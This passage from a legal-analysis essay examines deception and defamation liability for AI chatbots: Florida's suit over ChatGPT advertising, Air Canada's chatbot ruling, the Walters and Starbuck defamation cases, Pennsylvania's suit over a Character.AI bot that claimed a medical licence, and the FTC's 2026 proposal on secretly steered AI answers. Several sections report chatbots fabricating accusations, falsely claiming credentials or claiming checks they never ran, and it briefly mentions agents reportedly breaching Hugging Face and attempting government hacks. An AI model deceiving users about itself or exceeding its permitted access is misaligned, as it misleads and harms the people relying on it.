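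OpenAI's written claims are more specific. It wrote on its blog in July 2025 that ChatGPT's agent could update spreadsheets with new financial data and outperformed humans on data science tasks. It says on a help page that a research tool produces "cited, structured outputs". Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

Florida alleges that these advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent information. As evidence of error, it cites the broadcasters' study of news answers, a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, fines on lawyers who cited fictitious cases in court filings, and incorrect tax advice, including "You do NOT need a CPA" (a certified accountant). Elsewhere in the complaint, it cites the British study of medical scenarios. Florida concludes that ChatGPT is "incapable of performing in the way consumers are made to expect". But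 it never specifies how often consumers expect ChatGPT to be right, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT falls short.

The same reasoning supports three counts under Florida's consumer protection statute, for deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices. In the deception count, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks while knowing that it often gives inaccurate information. In the unfairness count, Florida says consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs "any benefit of using ChatGPT". That will be hard to prove for wrong answers in general, since Florida itself says that millions of people in the state use the product. The separate fraud count concerns only the safety of teenagers, so the case about accuracy depends mainly on the deception count.

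Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's, but it asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers "to the consumer's detriment", while the FTC asks whether the claim is material. Florida has an advantage over a private plaintiff in California who has lost no money. Its statute covers services that a company offers or distributes "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the state argues that people who use ChatGPT without paying give OpenAI valuable data in return.

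### What a commercial about a farm promises

A tribunal could easily find that the farm campaign presents ChatGPT as useful for diagnosing crops, because the campaign shows it doing that. But this claim is probably true, so Florida needs a stronger one, for example that ChatGPT is usually right about crops or that a farmer can act on its diagnosis without checking it.

Suppose ChatGPT correctly identifies 85 of every 100 crop diseases from photographs. It is then useful and usually right, but a farmer who sprays a whole field without checking its answer has about a one in seven chance of treating the wrong disease. On these numbers, Florida would win only if a significant minority of reasonable viewers took the commercial to mean that they need not check ChatGPT's answers.

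Florida uses its own words, "reliability" and "trustworthiness", to describe the campaign's message, and the complaint does not quote any line from the campaign. The message would have to come mostly from what the family does on screen. Viewers see the farmer rely on ChatGPT if she reads the diagnosis and immediately orders a fungicide, but see her using it as one source of advice if she compares the diagnosis with what she already knows. The café film is an easier case because the owner signs the lease.

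The FTC's guides on endorsements may help Florida if the families are real customers. Under the guides, viewers are likely to take one customer's experience with a central feature of a product as typical of what others will get. Florida could then argue that other farmers should generally get results about as good as those in the commercial, without having to show that the commercial promised perfection. If the families are fictional, Florida can still argue that the commercials demonstrate the product, but the guides do not directly apply.

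The allegation that the advertisements never mention mistakes adds little by itself, because the FTC treats silence as deceptive only when the missing fact would correct a belief the seller has created. Florida first has to show that OpenAI created such a belief. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes the suit as alleging that OpenAI "actively downplayed" dangerous errors. Proof of downplaying would be stronger than proof of silence, but the part of the complaint about reliability does not quote OpenAI downplaying any error.

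### Whether the evidence fits the advertisements

None of Florida's evidence measures how well ChatGPT diagnoses crop problems, prices tamales or helps people repair cars. The news study would be good evidence only against an advertisement that recommended ChatGPT for following the news.

Florida quotes three chatbot statements from the review of 47,000 conversations, including one that school shootings are "a perfect tool for the deep state". The statements are alarming, but three examples can't establish an error rate, and Florida's complaint doesn't include what the users had asked. A chatbot that produces nonsense after a long conversation about conspiracies may still keep accurate harvest records.

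The lawyers' cases have a similar weakness. Florida mentions fines of $10,000 in California, $5,000 in New York and $1,000 in Florida, and quotes a Florida appeals judge who has seen a growing number of filings with AI misuse. Wider use alone could explain that increase. If 10,000 lawyers used ChatGPT and 1% of them filed an invented case, courts would see 100 such filings. If 40,000 lawyers then used a version that misled only 0.5% of them, courts would see 200, even though the product misled lawyers half as often.

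These cases are better evidence of what users believe. The lawyers had professional training and risked public embarrassment, yet they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. If they trusted ChatGPT that much, a small-business owner who does the same may well count as reasonable. OpenAI could reply that the lawyers were careless, since courts fined them for not checking. The fines also don't show that OpenAI's advertising caused the lawyers' trust.

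The tax example is more relevant to the farm and tamale campaigns, because a family business needs to keep accounts. But one bad answer is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gets tax questions wrong. Florida could hire accountants to grade its answers to several hundred ordinary small-business questions, which would cost little compared with the rest of the litigation.

Florida's most relevant evidence concerns health. The British study tested ordinary people who asked chatbots about symptoms, and OpenAI's posts, as Florida describes them, promote a similar use to similar people. The complaint cites this study when discussing danger, but the study supports the reliability case better than the news study does.

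The evidence is least useful against OpenAI's most specific claim, that ChatGPT's agent beats humans at data science. Florida quotes this claim but cites no test that contradicts it. The invented cases seem relevant to the claim about "cited, structured outputs", because both concern sources, but that claim describes a particular research tool, and Florida does not show that the lawyers used it.

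Some of the evidence is also old. The British study used GPT-4o, and the New York fine appears to come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case. By Florida's own account, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026, and its later models can search the web and read uploaded files. A court should not assume that they make the same mistakes as often. But OpenAI cannot defend a 2025 advertisement with a 2026 model's performance, so each claim needs evidence about the product on sale when OpenAI made it.

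Florida could avoid some of these problems by alleging that OpenAI lacked substantiation. Florida courts give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and the FTC would ask what tests of crop diagnosis OpenAI had before it launched the farm campaign. The deception count, as filed, alleges false statements and failures to warn, but not a lack of substantiation. That allegation would fail if OpenAI had run a good test, and Florida would still have to identify an objective claim in the campaign.

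### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer or a motion to dismiss since the Florida case returned to state court. The public statement quoted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) was about developing AI safely and did not address accuracy, so OpenAI's likely defences must be inferred from the law and from its arguments in other suits.

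OpenAI's best defence to the broad claims is probably puffery. It could say that the commercials celebrate family businesses and make no measurable promise about accuracy. It could also call the remark about Ph.D. experts puffery, though "Ph.D. level" is more specific than ordinary praise. The defence does not cover the data science claim, which OpenAI would have to support with results. It is also weaker for commercials that show the product completing a task, because viewers can reasonably expect the product to perform that task.

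**Warnings in the product** are a bigger problem for Florida than its complaint suggests. The allegation about missing disclosures covers only the advertisements and omits the warning under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes. The warning cannot change what a commercial conveyed, but someone who starts with the free version sees it before she pays or relies on an answer. OpenAI could therefore argue that the commercial was unlikely to mislead her to her detriment, although the warning doesn't indicate how often ChatGPT is wrong.

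**The terms of use** will probably help OpenAI less. In its 2024 terms, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Florida alleges that the terms are take-it-or-leave-it and give consumers no reasonable opportunity to understand how ChatGPT works. In a separate count about children's data, it also points out that people can start using ChatGPT without an account, before they see any terms. The terms could also hurt OpenAI. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, and the terms are evidence that OpenAI knew people might rely too much on the answers.

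**The First Amendment** has come up in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow argued in federal court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. That dispute is about what ChatGPT told the shooter. Advertisements have less protection, and the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. OpenAI could still argue that its advertisements were truthful. It has a stronger free speech argument against Florida's attempt to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language, because that would restrict the answers themselves.

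Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. It should not protect OpenAI's advertisements, because OpenAI wrote or approved them. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let families sue a messaging app over its promise to unmask users who sent harassing messages, even though other users had written the messages, but it rejected the families' product liability claims. The decision does not bind a Florida court, but the same distinction should let Florida challenge what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, whether or not Section 230 covers ChatGPT's answers.

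OpenAI has made two other arguments in the Florida State University suits that are less useful here. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The first argument depends on the information being factual, but the reliability complaint is that it is often false. The second could defeat Florida's strict liability counts, but the consumer protection statute also covers services. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also argued in September that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. In a deception case, Florida can argue that OpenAI had to correct an impression its own advertising created.

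### The injunction Florida wants

The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026) reports that Florida filed a motion in September for a temporary injunction that would, before trial, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

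Most of the new evidence The Next Web describes concerns incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and attempted hacks of government websites. These incidents may be serious evidence about safety, but they don't help a court decide whether ChatGPT diagnoses crops as well as the commercials imply, because an agent that breaks into a website may still be very good at its task.

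An order not to misrepresent accuracy would also be difficult to follow. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. OpenAI would know what to change if the court forbade it to show ChatGPT making a medical diagnosis without also stating how often ordinary users get a correct one. But if the order only forbade "misrepresenting reliability", the parties would have to argue about the farm commercial again to determine whether OpenAI had complied.

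The motion could still lead to the first judicial opinion on Florida's theory, because courts usually consider how likely the plaintiff is to win before granting a temporary injunction. Such an opinion would be preliminary, and the judge could rule on the requests about children without addressing accuracy.

### The bridal designer and the pastor

Craddock, the bridal designer, alleges violations of California and Colorado consumer protection laws. The Daily Journal reports that she also alleges negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, and breach of the contract that ChatGPT purported to sign. Her case is before Judge Tse, who is also hearing the suit against Anthropic. If she relies on the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, she will face the same question about business use as Kahn.

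She defines her expectation more carefully than Florida does. She says she expected "materially accurate, non-deceptive, and appropriately qualified output", particularly on legal and business questions, so she doesn't have to argue that anyone promised her perfect contracts. An agreement with a clear note about which protections were missing might have met her standard. She still has to show that OpenAI created this expectation.

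Craddock alleges in part that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to communicate "authoritatively in the first person", which made people more likely to rely on it. This claim is about the product's design, so she would not need to find an advertisement that mentions contracts. It gets some support from Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgment. But Craddock also had doubts about ChatGPT's truthfulness, and Feldman told the Daily Journal that courts will have to consider whether any warnings were sufficient and whether she used the product properly.

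The pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care for blood clots has sued in California state court, mainly over the advice itself. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT often mixed the advice with spiritual guidance. It is unclear whether he also sues under a consumer protection statute. His allegation that OpenAI advertised safeguards for medical crises could support a deception claim, because he could compare a specific statement with what the product did. To bring that claim under California's consumer statutes, he would need to show that he relied on the statement, not only on ChatGPT's answers.

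### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending both companies subpoenas, which reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

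A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC can close an investigation without accusing anyone. The reported demands do not specifically mention accuracy claims. If the FTC did ask for OpenAI's internal error rates on the tasks in its commercials, those figures would be better evidence of whether the commercials are misleading than anything Florida has cited so far.

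## Who answers for false statements made by the chatbot itself

A chatbot's answer can itself be a misleading statement, separate from any claim in the company's marketing. Suppose the café owner asks the lease chatbot whether she will get a refund if she cancels this month, and it wrongly says yes. The company has misinformed a customer about its own terms. If the chatbot wrongly says that her lease allows subletting, the company has misinformed her about someone else's document. The law treats these two mistakes quite differently.

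### A business's chatbot on the business's own rules

The best-known decision about a business's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its answer contained a link to the correct policy.

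Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot".

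Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy page. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it held that parents need not read the back of a toddler snack packet to correct a misleading impression given by the pictures on the front.

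Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes he listed actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

The decision does not bind courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline relied on contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never considered whether such terms could exclude liability for a chatbot's mistakes. It also did not explain how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's chat took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the answer in advance, although people often cite the case as one about hallucination. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and the step is easiest to justify when a business is describing its own rules.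 An airline knows its refund policy and can test its chatbot against it, but no company can check a chatbot's answers to every question about the world.

Rivers did not mention any warning on the chatbot. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada that day to ask about the size of the discount. If Air Canada had displayed "can make mistakes" under the chat box, it could have argued that Moffatt should have asked about the deadline too. But customers can't tell from such a warning which answers to doubt, and they are unlikely to find a better source on Air Canada's refunds than the airline itself.

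If an airline's chatbot answers 200,000 refund questions a year and gets 2% wrong, it misinforms 4,000 customers. In a deception case, the FTC would not have to prove that the airline was careless. It would probably care most about how often the chatbot was wrong.

#### The 2023 warning to banks

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer banking and lending, warned financial institutions that they must "competently interact with customers" even when they use chatbots, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB warns AI chatbots in banking must comply with law* (2023). The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the research report behind the warning, assumes that customers rightly expect straightforward answers "regardless of the processes or technologies used". Katten's *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?* lists the agency's conditions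 for using a chatbot, which include giving reliable and accurate responses and recognising when a customer is exercising a legal right. A customer who types that she never made a card payment may be starting a formal dispute, even if she doesn't use the word "dispute".

The CFPB also warned that a bank may break the law if its chatbot gives inaccurate information where the law requires accuracy. The report was still on the agency's website in July 2026, but the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor describes it as past guidance and contrasts it with the FTC's more lenient view of hallucinations. Its status may matter less than it seems, because a research report creates no legal duties, and the banking statutes that do create them apply whatever the CFPB now thinks of its report.

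### Walters v. OpenAI

General chatbots mostly answer questions about the world. American judges have considered false answers to such questions in defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage people's reputations.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he gave it. After further requests, it made up a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. According to ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

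Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without explaining her reasons in detail, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The first was that the answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts". Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning that such a reader knew ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated disclaimers, and would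 not have believed the answer without trying to verify it.

Riehl had specific reasons to doubt the summary beyond the usual warning. AEI, a think tank, notes that ChatGPT's messages to him had stated that it could not access the internet and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. He also had inside knowledge of the foundation. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a "can make mistakes" warning would be enough on its own for a stranger to the foundation who got the same accusation on the first attempt.

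In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters's lawyers compare OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. The comparison is good because an accusation can do damage even if the reader isn't sure it is true. If a chatbot tells a charity that a candidate for treasurer embezzled money, the charity will probably hire someone else, even if it thinks there is only a one in five chance that the accusation is true.

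According to NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, OpenAI argued that users who have been warned cannot reasonably take ChatGPT's responses as accurate factual statements. This argument is awkward for OpenAI because its customers pay for answers to factual questions. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks Cason's assumption about readers may become harder to defend as people trust AI more, despite any disclaimers.

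The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how careful the company had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and did not rebut an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". Goldman comments that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the industry's standard, which may leave smaller companies at a disadvantage. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, but he did not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

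The third ground was that Walters had conceded he suffered no damages. A case with so many weaknesses is not strong authority on warnings. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat defamation claims, suits of this kind would be pointless.

### Starbuck v. Google

In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed a more serious suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), to proceed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing over 22 statements that he alleges Google's AI generated about him between August and October 2025. They include accusations of rape and a claim that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

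The 22 statements in Starbuck's suit came after Google had merged Bard, its earlier chatbot, into Gemini, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard. Starbuck uses Bard's earlier answers to argue that Google knew about the problem. He had complained publicly in December 2023 and again in February 2024. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements is dated 14 August.

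Google cited *Walters* and argued that, because of its warnings, no reasonable person could have relied on the statements. Adams did not decide whether that was right. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the warnings, and Google had not supplied evidence of their wording, their prominence, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. Cason had that kind of information about Riehl. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a particular recipient believed the statement, so a claim could still succeed even if a recipient, like Riehl, did not believe it.

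The ruling rests on Delaware's low standard for starting a suit, which requires only that a claim be "reasonably conceivable". Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accuses of routinely inventing things. Adams replied that the admissions could be true, which was enough at this stage.

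The chatbot's own claims about how many users saw the false statements would probably have very little value as evidence at trial. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations, and a language model can invent a user count just as it can invent a criminal record. Starbuck's letters could be far better evidence. If they identified the false statements and the people responsible at Google ignored them, he could show that Google knew about specific errors. Walters had no such evidence against OpenAI.

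The two rulings are compatible, because Walters's suit also survived a motion to dismiss and failed only when the court considered the evidence. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question.

### Why defamation law asks a different question

Deception law protects customers, while defamation law protects the person a statement is about, who may never have used the chatbot or seen an advertisement for it. A court in a defamation case therefore examines a particular answer, but a tribunal in a deception case usually examines what the company led its customers to expect.

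Cason and the FTC would also consider different readers. Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood, and Riehl was an experienced user whom ChatGPT had warned repeatedly. The FTC would ask what a significant minority of the audience understood. If an advertisement led 15% of reasonable viewers to believe they could rely on ChatGPT's summaries of lawsuits, Riehl's doubts would not help OpenAI, because the FTC has won cases in which a similar share of consumers took a false meaning from an advertisement.

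Fault matters much more in defamation than in deception law. A public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, whereas the FTC doesn't have to prove even negligence. According to Adams, Walters tried to prove malice by arguing that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The argument failed because knowing that a product makes mistakes doesn't amount to knowing that a particular statement is false. In a deception case, the same marketing would be central, because the tribunal would ask what "research tool" led buyers to expect and how often ChatGPT met that expectation.

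Winning one kind of case could hurt a company in the other. If OpenAI argues that no reasonable user takes ChatGPT's answers as fact, Florida can ask why OpenAI's commercials show a farmer using those answers to run a farm. If the commercials show her checking the answers, OpenAI could fairly reply that the answers are only leads.

### Whether an answer is the company's own representation

Rivers readily treated the refund advice as Air Canada's own statement. It is less natural to treat a general chatbot's answer about a lease as a representation by the company that sells the chatbot. There are still good reasons to do so, since the company built the system, no outside author wrote the answer, and the company delivers it under its own name. But deception law doesn't require fault, so if every answer counted as the company's representation, the company could break the law whenever a hallucination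 misled someone about something important to them, even if it had advertised its error rate honestly. Cason refused to impose liability without fault under defamation law. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the FTC has likewise proposed that hallucinations are not deceptive in themselves, though misrepresenting how likely they are can be.

Courts have generally protected the publishers of books that contain errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI company could cite this decision, but Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, while the AI company's own system composes the answers.

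The case for treating an answer as the company's representation is much stronger when the chatbot describes itself. Suppose the lease chatbot tells the café owner that it has checked her lease against current state law, when it ran no search. That is a claim about what the product did, and it may lead her to rely on the product or keep paying for it. The company is also the natural authority on its own product, as Air Canada was on its refunds.

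Craddock's contracts, in which ChatGPT promised to tell the truth, are statements of this kind. She would still have to show that a reasonable user would take such promises seriously. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often made them and did nothing about it, because a known pattern is harder to excuse than one strange conversation.

### The chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist

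Pennsylvania is suing Character Technologies over a chatbot's claims about its own qualifications. The company runs Character.AI, where people create fictional characters and chat with them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

The suit centres on a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports the state's allegations. When an investigator wrote about feeling sad and empty, the bot mentioned depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also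 claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. Dechert, a law firm, adds that the investigator had asked directly about the licence, and that Emilie had over 45,000 user interactions by mid-April. That figure does not show how many users believed Emilie was a doctor.

The company replied that its characters are fictional and intended for entertainment. It said every chat has prominent disclaimers reminding users that a character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. Other notices tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

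A notice that everything is fiction is stronger than a warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes". That warning is consistent with almost any claim, while the fiction notice, if users believe it, implies that Emilie has no licence. The company can also point to the setting. Someone who chats with a pirate character doesn't think the pirate owns a ship, and a psychiatrist in a story might well mention her licence.

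That argument works best for users who treat the chat as fiction. It is weaker for a user who sincerely asks whether Emilie has a licence, because the bot answers the exact question that worries her and gives her a licence number, which she could use to look up a real doctor. Under the *Removatron* test for disclaimers, a general notice shown in every chat may not be enough when a specific answer contradicts it.

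A copy test could measure how well the notice works. Researchers could show two groups of Character.AI users the conversation and the notice, with the chatbot's false answer about the licence in the first group's version and an honest answer in the second's. If 18% of the first group and 5% of the second believed that a licensed professional was assessing them, the false answer would have misled about 13 users in 100 despite the notice.

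The Pennsylvania court may not have to decide whether the notice prevents deception, because the state sued under its Medical Practice Act. The act forbids practising medicine or offering to practise it without a licence, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The company could still use the notice to argue that a fictional consultation is not an offer of medical care. It could also point out that a user created Emilie, but that would be a weak answer to the false licence number if the company's model generated the number during the chat. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Kentucky has separately sued the company over alleged harm to minors.

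The state has asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the company from presenting its bots as licensed medical professionals. The problem extends beyond Emilie. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported in June that chatbots on five websites claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licences when the news organisation Spotlight PA prompted them.

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration also wants a law requiring companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. This would help a user who thinks a human psychiatrist is typing, but not necessarily one who thinks the state has licensed the software. To correct both beliefs, the chatbot would have to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it has a licence.

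## The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering of AI answers

Most of the wrong answers in the cases so far look like mistakes, but a company could also train its chatbot to serve an aim users don't know about. Suppose the maker of the café owner's lease chatbot earns a commission from landlords on every signed lease, and trains the chatbot to leave out clauses that favour landlords. The omissions would be deliberate, and a notice that AI can make mistakes would not lead the café owner to suspect them.

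In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat such hidden aims as deceptive, although its examples mostly concerned ideology, not commissions. The FTC (2026) announced the draft on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. The Federal Register published it on 7 July as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the public could comment until 31 July.

The proposal grew out of Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two digital rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which all oppose the proposal, traces it further back to an order Trump signed in July 2025 on the AI models that the federal government buys. That order listed critical race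 theory, unconscious bias and several other ideas as objectionable.

The December order was about state laws, but the FTC enforces a law against deceiving consumers, so it needed to explain why altering a chatbot's answers would deceive them.

### A promise about the company's aim

The FTC's argument has four steps:

1. By marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, AI companies represent that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
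2. People have learned to trust these systems on subjects from education to health and finance, so they reasonably expect a system to pursue the objective they give it. For a factual question, that includes accuracy.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward a different aim is therefore likely to mislead its users.
4. The company's reason doesn't matter. It may want profit or political influence, or it may be trying to comply with a state law.

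The promise in the first step is about what the company is trying to do. A company whose chatbot misses a serious problem in one lease out of eight keeps this promise if it was honestly trying to do better. "98% accurate" is a more demanding claim, because good intentions don't make it true. So even if the FTC is right about the implied promise, users can learn very little from it about how often a chatbot will be right.

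In a passage that Sayyed quotes, the FTC also accepts that AI systems have several aims at once and that this will "often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations". It exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. In a footnote, it concedes that it may be hard to define exactly what counts as bias, but says that a system is biased if a company forces it to pursue a single ideological objective "over all else".

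### Honest errors and deliberate steering

The FTC treats hallucinations differently from steering. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the agency attributes hallucinations to technological and resource limits, not design decisions, and so does not think they raise Section 5 concerns by themselves. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a company can still deceive people about how common hallucinations are. If a company advertises an error rate of one in 50 when the true rate is closer to one in five, the FTC can apply the ordinary test for a false claim without alleging steering.

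The proposal therefore changes little for most people who complain about wrong answers. ChatGPT may have given Craddock poor confidentiality agreements, but her reported allegations do not suggest that OpenAI wanted it to.

Some errors result from both a technical limit and a business decision. Suppose the lease chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its engineers could make it decline the 30 questions it is least sure about, and then only 8 of the remaining 70 answers would be wrong. Users would avoid 12 wrong answers and lose 18 right ones. If the company lets the chatbot answer everything because refusals drive customers away, it has chosen to accept 12 errors that it knew how to prevent.

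The FTC would probably count these 12 as technical errors, since nobody trained the chatbot to prefer a false answer. Sayyed supports the exemption for hallucinations and wants the FTC to extend it to the ordinary balancing of design aims. But an exemption that broad would need a limit. Otherwise, a company could claim it for a chatbot it had knowingly trained to reassure users when they needed correcting.

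A company that quietly moves subscribers to a cheaper, less accurate model could also rely on the phrase "resource constraints," arguing that it still offers the best output its budget allows. Subscribers would have a better case if the company had told them which model they were paying for.

### What the FTC would accept as disclosure

Under the FTC's proposal, a company could avoid liability by disclosing "clearly and conspicuously" that its systems put certain objectives ahead of what users request and otherwise expect. The disclosure would have to dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the best possible answer.

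A disclosure in the terms of service would not be enough, because few users read them. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the FTC requires a disclosure prominent enough to change what consumers expect. It has to be more prominent and persistent the more it contradicts what they would otherwise believe. Sayyed, who opposes much of the proposal, considers this part consistent with the 1983 statement and with decisions such as *Removatron*.

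Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the FTC gives companies little guidance on how to word a disclosure, beyond suggesting that boilerplate is unlikely to work. The café owner would learn almost nothing if the lease chatbot disclosed that "answers may reflect several objectives." "Landlords pay us, and this tool may not flag clauses that favour them" would correct her belief, but it would also persuade most tenants to use something else, so a company in that position would probably stop the steering.

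### Whether companies made this promise

Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC pieced together its implied promise from several companies' slogans, many of them puffery, without the outside evidence of consumers' understanding that he thinks *Kraft* requires.

The quotations support him. The FTC relied on OpenAI's remark that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Szóka and colleagues show that the remark comes from an article about why language models hallucinate, and that the next sentence calls hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve". A person who read both sentences would not think OpenAI was promising accurate answers.

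The companies also promise different things. The three digital rights groups contrast xAI's offer of "unfiltered answers" from its chatbot Grok with Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers who want an unfiltered chatbot may expect a different design from those who want a cautious one. The International Center for Law & Economics examined major providers' representations and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement under the proposal.

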